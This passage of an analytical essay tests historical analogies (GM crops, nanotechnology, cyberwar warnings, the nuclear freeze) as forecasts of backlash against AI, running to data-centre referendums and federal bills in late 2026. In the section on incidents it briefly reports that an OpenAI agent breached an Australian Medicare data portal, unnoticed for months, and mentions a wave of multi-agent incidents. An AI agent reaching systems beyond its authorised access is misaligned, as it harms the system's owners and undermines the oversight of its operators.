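People who wanted nanotechnology to succeed had similar worries. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that public reactions to GM food had gone from "wow" to "yuck", and that nanotechnology could follow. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet from the British think tank Demos, described policymakers and scientists as desperate to avoid a repeat of the GM controversy. By the time the British government held a national debate on modified crops in 2003, companies and officials had already committed themselves, so the public could change very little. Wilsdon and Willis thought nanotechnology was about where biotechnology had been around 1980, which left time to do better.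 They wanted people to discuss who would own and benefit from the technology, as well as whether it was safe. They warned that without a meaningful debate soon, scientists "could be facing another public backlash" (quoted in Pincock, *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*).

In 2006 the philosopher Ronald Sandler and W. D. Kay argued that the comparison with GM food overstated the chance of a backlash against nanotechnology. Sandler later explained that many people expect food to be natural but already think of most other industries as artificial. The Dutch scholar Arie Rip disputed the history behind the comparison. According to *nanophobia phobia* (2006), a blog post about his argument, Rip pointed out that critics had attacked genetic engineering from the beginning, so there had never been a switch from "wow" to "yuck". He also thought that much of the concern about public fear came from people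 inside nanotechnology, and that the public was not yet afraid.

The dissenters were right, as Jaspers (2012) found in *Not Another GMO* that European campaigns against nanotechnology were almost non-existent and that fewer than half of Europeans knew what it was. Thomas's forecasts for 2005 and 2010 had plainly failed. The forecast for 2015 is harder to judge, because computer chips by then had parts only a few dozen nanometres wide. Chipmakers were very powerful, which would support the forecast if chips count as nanotechnology, but Thomas was warning about something newer.

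The calm had exceptions. Protesters in Grenoble, France, prevented a public debate, and others forced the organisers of a national series to cancel meetings. Friends of the Earth called for a moratorium on nanomaterials in food. In 2009 the European Parliament approved a law requiring labels on cosmetics that contain certain nanomaterials, and the next year France adopted a law requiring companies to report their use of such materials.

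The nearest thing to a GM-style ban came later and attracted much less attention. France banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that partly consists of nanoparticles, in food in 2020, and the rest of the EU followed in 2022. By then more than a billion people had received Covid vaccines that carried genetic instructions inside tiny particles of fat. Many people objected to the vaccines' genetic material, the speed of approval or compulsion, but far fewer objected to the particles.

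### Did the warnings prevent the backlash?

A warning can make itself false if people act on it. If European officials kept nanotechnology calm because forecasters had frightened them, the forecasters deserve some credit for a prediction that failed. Jaspers comes close to this view, and names three causes:

- *Institutions.* The European Commission planned to spend €3.5 billion on nanotechnology between 2007 and 2013, so it had a lot to lose. It also had new scientific committees to assess risks. Legislators were already revising the laws on chemicals and cosmetics, and could add a clause about nanomaterials without passing a separate "nano law".
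- *Learning.* Officials remembered the GM dispute. They started early on safety research, invited campaign groups to meetings and promised timely rules. In 2006 the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, warned that problems Europe did not address early would "come back later with more force".
- *Shared interests.* Many companies wanted clear rules that would reassure their customers. Environmental groups were busy with modified crops and the new chemicals law, and had few people to spare.

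Jaspers admits it is difficult to prove that officials learned from the GM case. Potočnik's remark shows what officials were thinking, but not that their actions changed the outcome.

Some evidence suggests that public discussions do not explain why nanotechnology met little opposition. They can hardly have reassured most Europeans, who did not know what nanotechnology was. Demos' *Nanodialogues*, for example, brought members of the public and scientists together over two years to discuss regulation, research funding and industry. Exercises of this size reach very few people. The discussions might still have worked indirectly by satisfying the campaign groups that would have had to organise any opposition.

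Europe also never had quite the debate that Wilsdon and Willis had asked for. Between 2001 and 2012 the Commission spent almost €19 million on the ethical, legal and social side of nanotechnology, about 0.4 percent of the €4.8 billion it budgeted for the technology from 2002 to 2013. Most official discussion was about whether particles were toxic. Wilsdon and Willis had argued that officials' mistake with GM crops was to discuss only safety. Officials largely did the same with nanotechnology, and there was still no backlash.

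France also fits the theory poorly, because its officials organised a national series of debates, yet it had the angriest protests. But activists in Grenoble had already been campaigning against a local nanotechnology centre for years, so the debates gave existing opponents a public platform.

The United States was calm as well, with fewer new rules. This proves little, since Americans had mostly been calm about modified crops.

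Jaspers argues that differences between GM technology and nanotechnology cannot fully explain why GM caused so much more trouble. Both had uncertain risks, disputed benefits, ethical critics and large companies behind them. But Jaspers treats science fiction about tiny robots as roughly equivalent to the food scares that came before the GM dispute. Europeans in the late 1990s had just learned that official assurances about beef were wrong. Nanotechnology did not follow a similar failure, and shoppers encountered it mainly in products they did not eat. Early work on safety probably helped keep European governments from passing conflicting bans, but the lack of public interest seems a better explanation for the lack of a public backlash.

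### Synthetic biology and the digital Pearl Harbor

Some of the same campaigners expected trouble over synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms that do things no natural organism does. In 2004 ETC Group asked what would happen if such organisms proved difficult to control, and called for an immediate moratorium on both laboratory experiments and releases. After Craig Venter's company put a laboratory-made genome into a bacterium in 2010, President Obama's bioethics commission advised against a moratorium. More than a hundred groups asked for one in 2012, with little effect. In a 2010 European survey, 83 percent of people had never heard of synthetic biology.

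In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. This call for restraint came from scientists themselves, so it resembles the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA far more than it does the dispute over GM food.

Synthetic biology is a weak test of the GM comparison, though, because the two cases are not independent. The GM controversy may have settled part of the synthetic biology debate in advance. European law already treats most organisms made with synthetic biology as genetically modified, so opponents had less reason to fight for new restrictions.

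Warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" drew their comparison from a war instead of an earlier technology. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told a congressional subcommittee that poorly protected computers put the country at risk of an electronic Pearl Harbor. In 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, used a similar phrase and described attackers derailing trains, poisoning water supplies and shutting down the power grid.

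Attackers have since done some of this on a smaller scale. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed a destructive program called NotPetya at Ukraine, and it spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. In 2021 criminals caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline, and petrol stations ran dry. No known cyberattack has killed people on the scale of Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died.

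The people who gave these warnings were right that computers were badly defended and that attackers would go after essential services. So far, they have been wrong to expect one enormous surprise attack instead of steady theft, spying and extortion. But most of them gave no date, so it is hard to say that their forecasts have failed. If the chance of such an attack had been 10 percent a year, the chance of going 35 years without one would have been only 2.5 percent (0.9³⁵). At 1 percent a year, it would have been 70 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence that disaster was not imminent, but almost no evidence that it couldn't happen.

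### An experiment with analogies

These examples cannot show whether analogies help forecasters in general, because nobody knows how well the same people would have done without them. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this directly. They suspected that people who forecast by analogy usually stop at the first example that supports what they already believe. Their method tries to prevent this in five steps:

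1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the outcomes on the list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In the experiment, the forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

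The last step takes the final judgement away from the expert, because Green and Armstrong thought experts know useful things but combine them badly.

They tried the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that nobody would recognise them. A 2004 draft of the article by Green and Armstrong gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
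|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players demand 55 percent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee challenges the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considers costly new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker proposes a deal to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
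| Two countries quarrel over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses threaten to strike over pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Experts using their own judgement did barely better than someone picking at random. Using similar past cases to make the forecasts raised accuracy to 46 percent. Accuracy reached 60 percent when an expert could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

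Neither long experience in conflict management nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped. After filling in the form, the experts made their own forecasts, which in 22 instances contradicted the outcomes of the cases they had listed. They were right 25 percent of the time, while the fixed rule, applied to the same experts' lists, was right 45 percent.

The results deserve some caution. Two conflicts, the dam and the sports players, account for about three quarters of the average improvement. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they put people who could think of no similar case in the unaided group, so the groups may have differed in knowledge as well as in method. Even at its best, the method was wrong 40% of the time.

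Forecasting a controversy over a technology is also very different from forecasting the nurses' dispute, which had three possible outcomes on the list and came to an end. The argument over nuclear power has lasted for more than half a century, has gone differently in France and Germany, and changed direction again after 2001. A forecaster who predicted in 1980 that Americans would turn against reactors would have looked right for decades but would look doubtful now. The 60 percent figure applied to experts with direct experience of two similar cases, and few experts have direct experience of two technology controversies from beginning to end.

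### The method applied to climate change

*The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished paper (Green, 2011), used analogies to forecast the outcome of warnings about climate change. A literature search and a request to experts produced 71 proposed analogies. Green kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of catastrophe caused by human activity and had called for strong action. By Green's coding, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20. Green concluded that global warming was the latest in a series of false alarms.

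In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman disputes how the paper coded two of its 26 cases. He had done research on one and read about the other. One case was the fear that power lines cause cancer. The paper coded this forecast as wrong in direction, as if power lines prevented cancer, when the usual view is that they have no effect. The other was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The paper gave it the same code, although most experts think radon causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. It also called government policy on radon harmful, but that policy was mostly advice to test homes.

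Gelman liked the general approach, which makes his criticism more damaging. A fixed rule stops the forecaster from adjusting the last step, but someone still has to choose and code the cases. If all 26 cases are false alarms, the rule can only predict another one. Gelman adds that radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, while nobody can put a similar limit on the harm from climate change.

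Forecasts based on physics were more accurate than those based on the 26 analogies. The world has kept warming much as climate scientists forecast, and 2024 was the hottest year on record.

### Choosing what AI resembles

People who compare AI with older technologies face the same problem in choosing cases. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, but he also wanted cases that differed from one another.

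Encryption scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. For years the American government restricted exports of strong encryption to protect national security. It could not stop the underlying mathematics and free software from spreading, and the restrictions brought the government into conflict with American technology companies.

Vermeer compares the four on features that affect how easily governments can control them:

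| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive to enter | Yes | Less and less | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then describes three possible futures. If advanced AI is dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most of the rules to industry and technical bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls might fail, as they did with encryption, and he would look instead to norms and trusted scientific bodies like those in genetic engineering.

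This is a sensible way to use analogies, because it specifies what would have to be true of AI for each one to apply. But it is not a forecast, since we cannot tell from the history of uranium whether AI will stay expensive. Vermeer accepts this limit and quotes a remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half."

The table also leaves a lot of room for judgement. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for military use because Vermeer sets biological weapons aside as a separate subject, but someone worried about engineered germs would write "yes". The table covers at most four of the 16 possible combinations of its four yes-or-no features. If AI turns out to be dangerous, useful to armies, expensive to develop and impossible to track through hardware, it will match none of them.

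Choosing cases because people already talk about them biases any estimate of how often technologies end up restricted, because it leaves out technologies that caused no argument. It is still a reasonable way to choose cases for collecting lessons.

### What five cases can support

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that the next major technology will face lasting restriction, meaning rules that hold it far below the level its makers want for at least twenty years. Of five past cases, the forecaster counts two as restricted (nuclear power and genetic engineering) and three as not (electricity, the internet and nanotechnology).

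Before looking at the cases, the forecaster assumes that every underlying rate of restriction from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The estimate for the next technology is then:

(restricted cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2) = (2 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 3/7, or about 43 percent

The two extra cases in the formula prevent overconfidence when the sample is small. Without them, a forecaster who had seen only one technology, which was restricted, would give the next one a 100 percent chance of being restricted.

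After five cases, there is a 95 percent probability that the underlying rate is between about 12 and 78 percent. That uncertainty matters more than the estimate, because a technology's makers would plan very differently for the low end of that range than for the high end.

The answer also depends on decisions about coding that reasonable people would make differently:

| Coding | Restricted | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
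|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 5 | 43% | 12–78% |
| Genetic engineering counts as unrestricted | 1 of 5 | 29% | 4–64% |
| The internet counts as restricted | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% |
| Europe and the United States count separately | 3 of 10 | 33% | 11–61% |

Changing a single case moves the estimate by 14 percentage points in either direction, and some of the cases are open to argument. An American farmer who has planted genetically modified soybeans since the 1990s could defend the second row, and someone who expects the new age limits on social media to spread and last could defend the third. Nuclear power is also debatable, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors in large part for financial reasons.

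The last row counts nuclear power as restricted in both Europe and the United States, though France is arguably an exception, and genetic engineering as restricted only in Europe. The interval is narrower because there are ten cases, but it is somewhat too narrow because the cases influenced one another and so contain less information than ten independent ones. Germans and Americans watched the same reactor accidents on television, and European officials handled nanotechnology as they did partly because of the GM dispute.

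If the cases were independent and the rate were about 40 percent, a forecaster would need roughly 90 technologies to reduce the uncertainty to ten percentage points either way, and there have not been 90 technologies as important as electricity.

### Arguments return more reliably than outcomes

Forecasters did much better at predicting what people would say about nanotechnology than at predicting which side would win. By 2004, when few products were on sale, critics had already made most of the arguments familiar from debates over nuclear power and genetic engineering. The engineer Eric Drexler had described the danger of runaway technology, which he called "grey goo", in 1986. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A member of the Green group in the European Parliament argued for accountability, saying that big business must not get ahead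 of regulators. Greenpeace compared carbon nanotubes with asbestos to raise concerns about unknown long-term effects. Other critics said that implants would blur the line between people and machines.

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the worry about self-copying machines but recommended that companies treat loose nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. Laboratories could test whether a particle damaged lungs, and regulators could require it to be listed on a label. European law later addressed this narrow worry, while arguments about ownership and human nature had little effect on legislation.

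Applying the calculation used for restriction to arguments shows that arguments are much easier to predict. Critics pressed the accountability argument against electricity, nuclear power, genetic engineering and the internet, and also raised it against nanotechnology. Five cases out of five give an estimated probability of 6/7, or 86 percent, that critics will raise it against the next technology, with an interval from 54 to almost 100 percent. But correctly predicting an argument that critics nearly always make shows little forecasting skill.

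Arguments recur partly because the same people carry them from one technology to the next, as ETC Group did, and because repeating them takes almost no effort. Whether opponents win depends on conditions that differ from case to case. European opponents of modified crops were helped by governments that could refuse to vote for approvals, a recent food scandal, and shoppers who could easily buy something else. Opponents of nanotechnology made nearly the same arguments but had almost none of these advantages.

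## What the historical patterns predict for AI, checked against events to 2026

Judging by the older controversies, several things should have happened in the AI debate by now. The table lists five of these predictions, the case that best supports each, and how each stood in early December 2026.

| Expectation | Older case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage turns from technical to political | Stem cell research | Undecided, probably met |
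| Opposition gathers around physical sites | Nuclear power | Met |
| Incidents strengthen demands for accountability | Three Mile Island | Met |
| Decisions move to new venues | Nuclear power | Met |
| Mass use brings acceptance | Electricity | Failed so far |

The score of three out of five does not measure how well history predicts, because nobody wrote this list down in 2022. Anyone drawing it up in December 2026 already knows how Americans voted on data centres and will tend to remember the parts of nuclear history that look similar. A different list could have scored worse. In the disputes over reactors and genetically modified crops, specialists were usually calmer than the public, so a forecaster could have expected AI's builders to reassure the public, but many of them have warned of its dangers instead.

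### Four studies of AI news, none recent enough

In Nisbet and Huge's model, political reporters take over a story once elected politicians start making the decisions. Checking this for AI requires articles from before and after that change, coded the same way.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Of these, 46 percent presented AI's benefits as outweighing its costs, and 37 percent presented the reverse. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. People from companies appeared in 155 articles, politicians and officials in 35, and activists in eight.

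Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those in which nobody quoted had one. Friendly sources may make coverage more positive, or reporters may choose sources to suit the story, calling the company about a product launch and a critic about a scandal.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found much the same in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, where progress and economic consequences dominated and ethics got little attention. The sample ends on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before ChatGPT came out.

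*Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first months. It found that the newspapers presented AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães criticizes the talk of inevitability for serving large technology companies, and says journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist AI.

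The largest study goes furthest into the political period. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to find and sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. On a sample that people had also sorted, the model did well. American outlets differed by political leaning:

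| Share of articles that mention | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |

The examples explain the third row, which looks surprising on its own. By 2024, partisan outlets were already emphasizing different problems. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones wrote about a mortgage algorithm that turned down applicants of colour. On safety failures, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones on guardrails that broke too easily.

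These studies' samples differ too much to show whether coverage shifted from business news to politics over time. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, while all three newspapers in Vicsek's study charge readers. A difference between the two samples might come from the year or from the newspaper. None of the four studies extends to 2025.

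The bills, campaign adverts and votes of 2026 generated political coverage of AI. But the expectation concerns political coverage's share of all AI coverage, and business coverage may have grown just as fast. Applying Nisbet and Huge's codebook to the same two newspapers for 2022 and 2026 could settle this.

Vicsek and colleagues also counted the articles about AI in the three newspapers they studied from 2010 to 2024. The number climbed from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023. Downs's issue-attention cycle has a single surge followed by a decline, so anyone who applied it to AI in 2021 would have concluded that the excitement was over.

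### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

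The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, present harms worried people more.

This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, which a frightening story about the future uses up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Extinction could still displace other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they don't show how years of such headlines would affect readers.

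In 2026, at least, campaigners against the two kinds of harm were mostly working together. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, and Consumer Reports signed the same letter to the Senate as the Future of Life Institute. The signatories demanded binding rules on catastrophic risks and said further protections for children also deserved attention. A critic could fairly point out that this put catastrophic risks first, although Common Sense Media still signed.

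### Opposition at the building site

Language models run in data centres, which local residents can oppose. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people, voted to give themselves a say over tax incentives for large developments. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described this as apparently the first American municipal vote of its kind. Seven months later, 41 such votes took place on one day.

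The most quoted result is that 46 of 47 local measures went against data centres. Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) and a *Telegraph* article excerpted in nuclear-news' *America's AI backlash will change the world* (2026) both give this as the result of the November election. But the figure, which comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, is the total for the year so far. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 measures went against data centres on 3 November, after all six earlier in the year. Three more votes were due in December.

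In 27 of the 40, voters approved a limit or a statement of opposition, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. In the other 13, they rejected something that would have helped a developer. The exception, not counted in the 40, was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 325 people, three quarters of those voting, rejected a proposal for extra reviews of large developments. Nine of the 40 were purely advisory.

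The result in 40 of the 41 votes can't be generalised to all American towns, because most of them took place where enough residents were already angry to collect signatures. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) notes that citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September. A poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) is a better guide to general opinion. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans, still a large majority, favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

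Voters told reporters they were concerned about the data centres' noise and their use of water, electricity and land. These complaints would apply equally to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI. Opponents of the Bodega Bay reactor were also protecting a particular place, and such disputes took years to become an argument about nuclear power in general. With AI, the general fears were already well known before most of the sites met local opposition.

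A data centre ban in Granville, Ohio, does not stop people there from using chatbots, and the developer can look for another town. Enough bans could still delay the industry's expansion. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors the day after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Delays were expensive for reactor builders when they were paying interest on unfinished plants, and AI companies have also borrowed heavily.

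### Incidents and the demand for someone to answer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

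This incident was an unpromising focusing event because nobody died, there was nothing to photograph, and the public heard about it three months late. But the delay made it politically useful. The agent's unintended behavior supports the runaway argument, but most politicians can do little about such behavior by themselves. A government can respond to the company's summer of silence, which supports the accountability argument, by requiring prompt reports.

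American campaigners drew the same conclusion from the summer's incidents. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signers cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts. They asked for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws.

Many of these organisations had wanted similar rules before the incidents, so the letter shows that they used the incidents, not that the incidents persuaded them. A change of position by someone who had opposed such rules would be better evidence, and President Trump may be an example. In mid-September he called the pressure for regulation "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A month later a new White House body, the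 Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and told an official to set up a system for reporting incidents. By December the force had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

The incidents were not the only cause of this. In the same weeks, the administration saw bad polls and lost an election, and METR published its finding that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Demands for accountability clearly grew after the incidents, as the older cases suggest, but it is harder to say how much they would have grown anyway.

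### Towns, courts, states and a new Congress

Critics of nuclear power gained ground when courts, counties and new committees took decisions away from a small group of officials. AI has never had an agency like the Atomic Energy Commission. Until recently, companies made most of the important decisions about it, so there was no classic policy monopoly to break. Even so, decisions about AI have quickly spread to more venues.

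Maine shows how opponents of a technology who are blocked in one venue can turn to another. Its legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, opponents elsewhere responded by turning to local ballots. In November, three Maine towns voted for six-month pauses and a fourth for a partial ban, and the governor had no power to veto these votes.

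AI disputes have also reached the courts, where eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general took their consumer-protection argument from New Mexico's case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how California's leaders then proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

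Congress had been the slowest. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Democrats later won control of both chambers.

Polls suggest that AI played a smaller part in the 2026 midterms than some press coverage claimed. In August, Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that local opposition to data centres had transformed the campaign. After the election, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, and another in which 3 percent called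 AI the country's most important problem. Technology and AI still ranked sixth in Democrats' advertising spending by subject, ahead of crime.

Campaigns don't usually spend that much on a subject that doesn't influence voters. The most likely explanation, given by Hashim and colleagues, is that AI made people angrier about electricity bills, jobs and corruption, and they then named one of those as their main concern. A poll that allows only one answer would miss AI's influence, as would a content analysis that coded an article about electricity bills under "economy".

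By 4 December three serious bills were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and developers are liable for some unintended actions of their models |

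All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In June the White House wanted Congress to block state AI laws, so this is a large change in six months.

The choice of department for an AI regulator has received too little attention. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so a regulator inside it would face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up. A regulator inside Commerce could be independent enough if the law gave it its own budget and gave its head a fixed term. Without those protections, critics could blame the first serious accident on the department's conflict of interest.

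Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report that Democrats disagree about whether to pursue moratoria, worker protection, safety audits or small steps that everyone likes. One insider told them "there is no plan," only factions fighting each other.

### The nuclear freeze as a model

Some campaigners have openly chosen a historical model. On 20 October a group called Irreplaceable organised a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners as different as National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. A month earlier, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), published in *The Nation*, had recommended the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as a source of lessons.

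The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, with each side able to check on the other. It grew quickly. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and later that year voters in nine of the ten states that voted on freeze resolutions approved them. The House of Representatives passed a version in 1983.

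President Reagan never adopted the nuclear freeze, and he won 49 states in 1984 even though polls usually found around 70 percent of Americans in favour of it. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Admirers of the freeze movement think it pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while his own admirers credit his weapons build-up. Whichever is right, Gorbachev's rise to power also contributed a great deal to the agreement.

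Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, considers the comparison with the freeze an embarrassment to those who make it. Writing in *National Review*, he calls them the most dogmatic opponents of AI and quotes Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics in the 1980s objected mainly that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead in medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. An AI freeze by both the United States and China would instead preserve an American lead, so China might reject it for the same reason that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic energy in 1946.

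Verification is a more serious obstacle. Satellite images could reveal the number of missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the company's records. On the other hand, the heads of the leading AI companies have asked for limits on their own technology, which no missile manufacturer ever did.

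The 1984 election is probably the most useful lesson for today's campaigners. Seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but voters still re-elected Reagan, who opposed it, because other issues mattered more to them. Opinion about AI now looks rather similar, with large majorities worried but very few voters putting it first. Data centre campaigners do have a tool the freeze movement lacked, because a town can ban a data centre by law, whereas state votes for the freeze only advised Washington. But a local ban doesn't prevent AI companies from training the same model somewhere else.

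### A billion users and a growing opposition

The hardest fact to explain with historical comparisons is that AI has become both very popular and very unpopular. More than a billion people use it, but in a September poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

These groups must overlap. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 62 percent of American adults interacted with AI at least several times a week. If 63 percent see that risk, then at least 25 percent must both use AI that often and see the risk (62 + 63 − 100). This minimum is rough because the polls were taken a year apart with different samples. The true overlap is probably much larger.

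The expectation that people accept a technology once they use it comes mostly from electricity, and history supports it less well than people assume. New Yorkers stopped fearing electric wires after the city had buried many of them and inspectors had a code to enforce, so familiarity does not deserve all the credit. The internet fits the expectation even less well. Facebook grew from about 2.1 billion monthly users at the end of 2017, just before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to about 2.9 billion four years later, while its reputation collapsed. Americans have eaten genetically modified corn and soybeans for thirty years, many without knowing it.

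Use is also a poor measure of approval. Some people use AI because their employer requires it, or because a search engine puts an unrequested summary above the results. Others like the product but distrust the company. The benefits and harms of AI also fall in different places. Someone in Port Washington gets the same chatbot wherever the data center is, but hears the noise only if they live near it, so they can consistently use the chatbot and vote against the data center.

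Another explanation for worry and use rising together applies far more to AI than to electric light. With most technologies, daily use teaches people that the thing is less dangerous than they feared. But an accountant who watches an AI system finish a week's work in ten minutes learns that it is useful and also gains a reason to fear for their job. Each improvement in the system is more evidence for the warning that it could replace them. If this conjecture is right, worry and use should keep rising together as long as the systems keep improving. A survey that followed the same people before and after they began using AI at work would test it.

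There is a case for changing the verdict from "failed" to "undecided", since electricity took decades to become ordinary and ChatGPT is four years old. One could also argue that AI's billion users have already accepted it, whatever people tell pollsters. But public opposition has begun to change local laws and has featured heavily in campaign adverts. Acceptance should mean at least that opposition is shrinking, and so far it isn't.

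### Five conditional forecasts

Each of these forecasts has a date and a result that would prove it wrong. The probabilities are rough because a few old cases cannot support precise ones.

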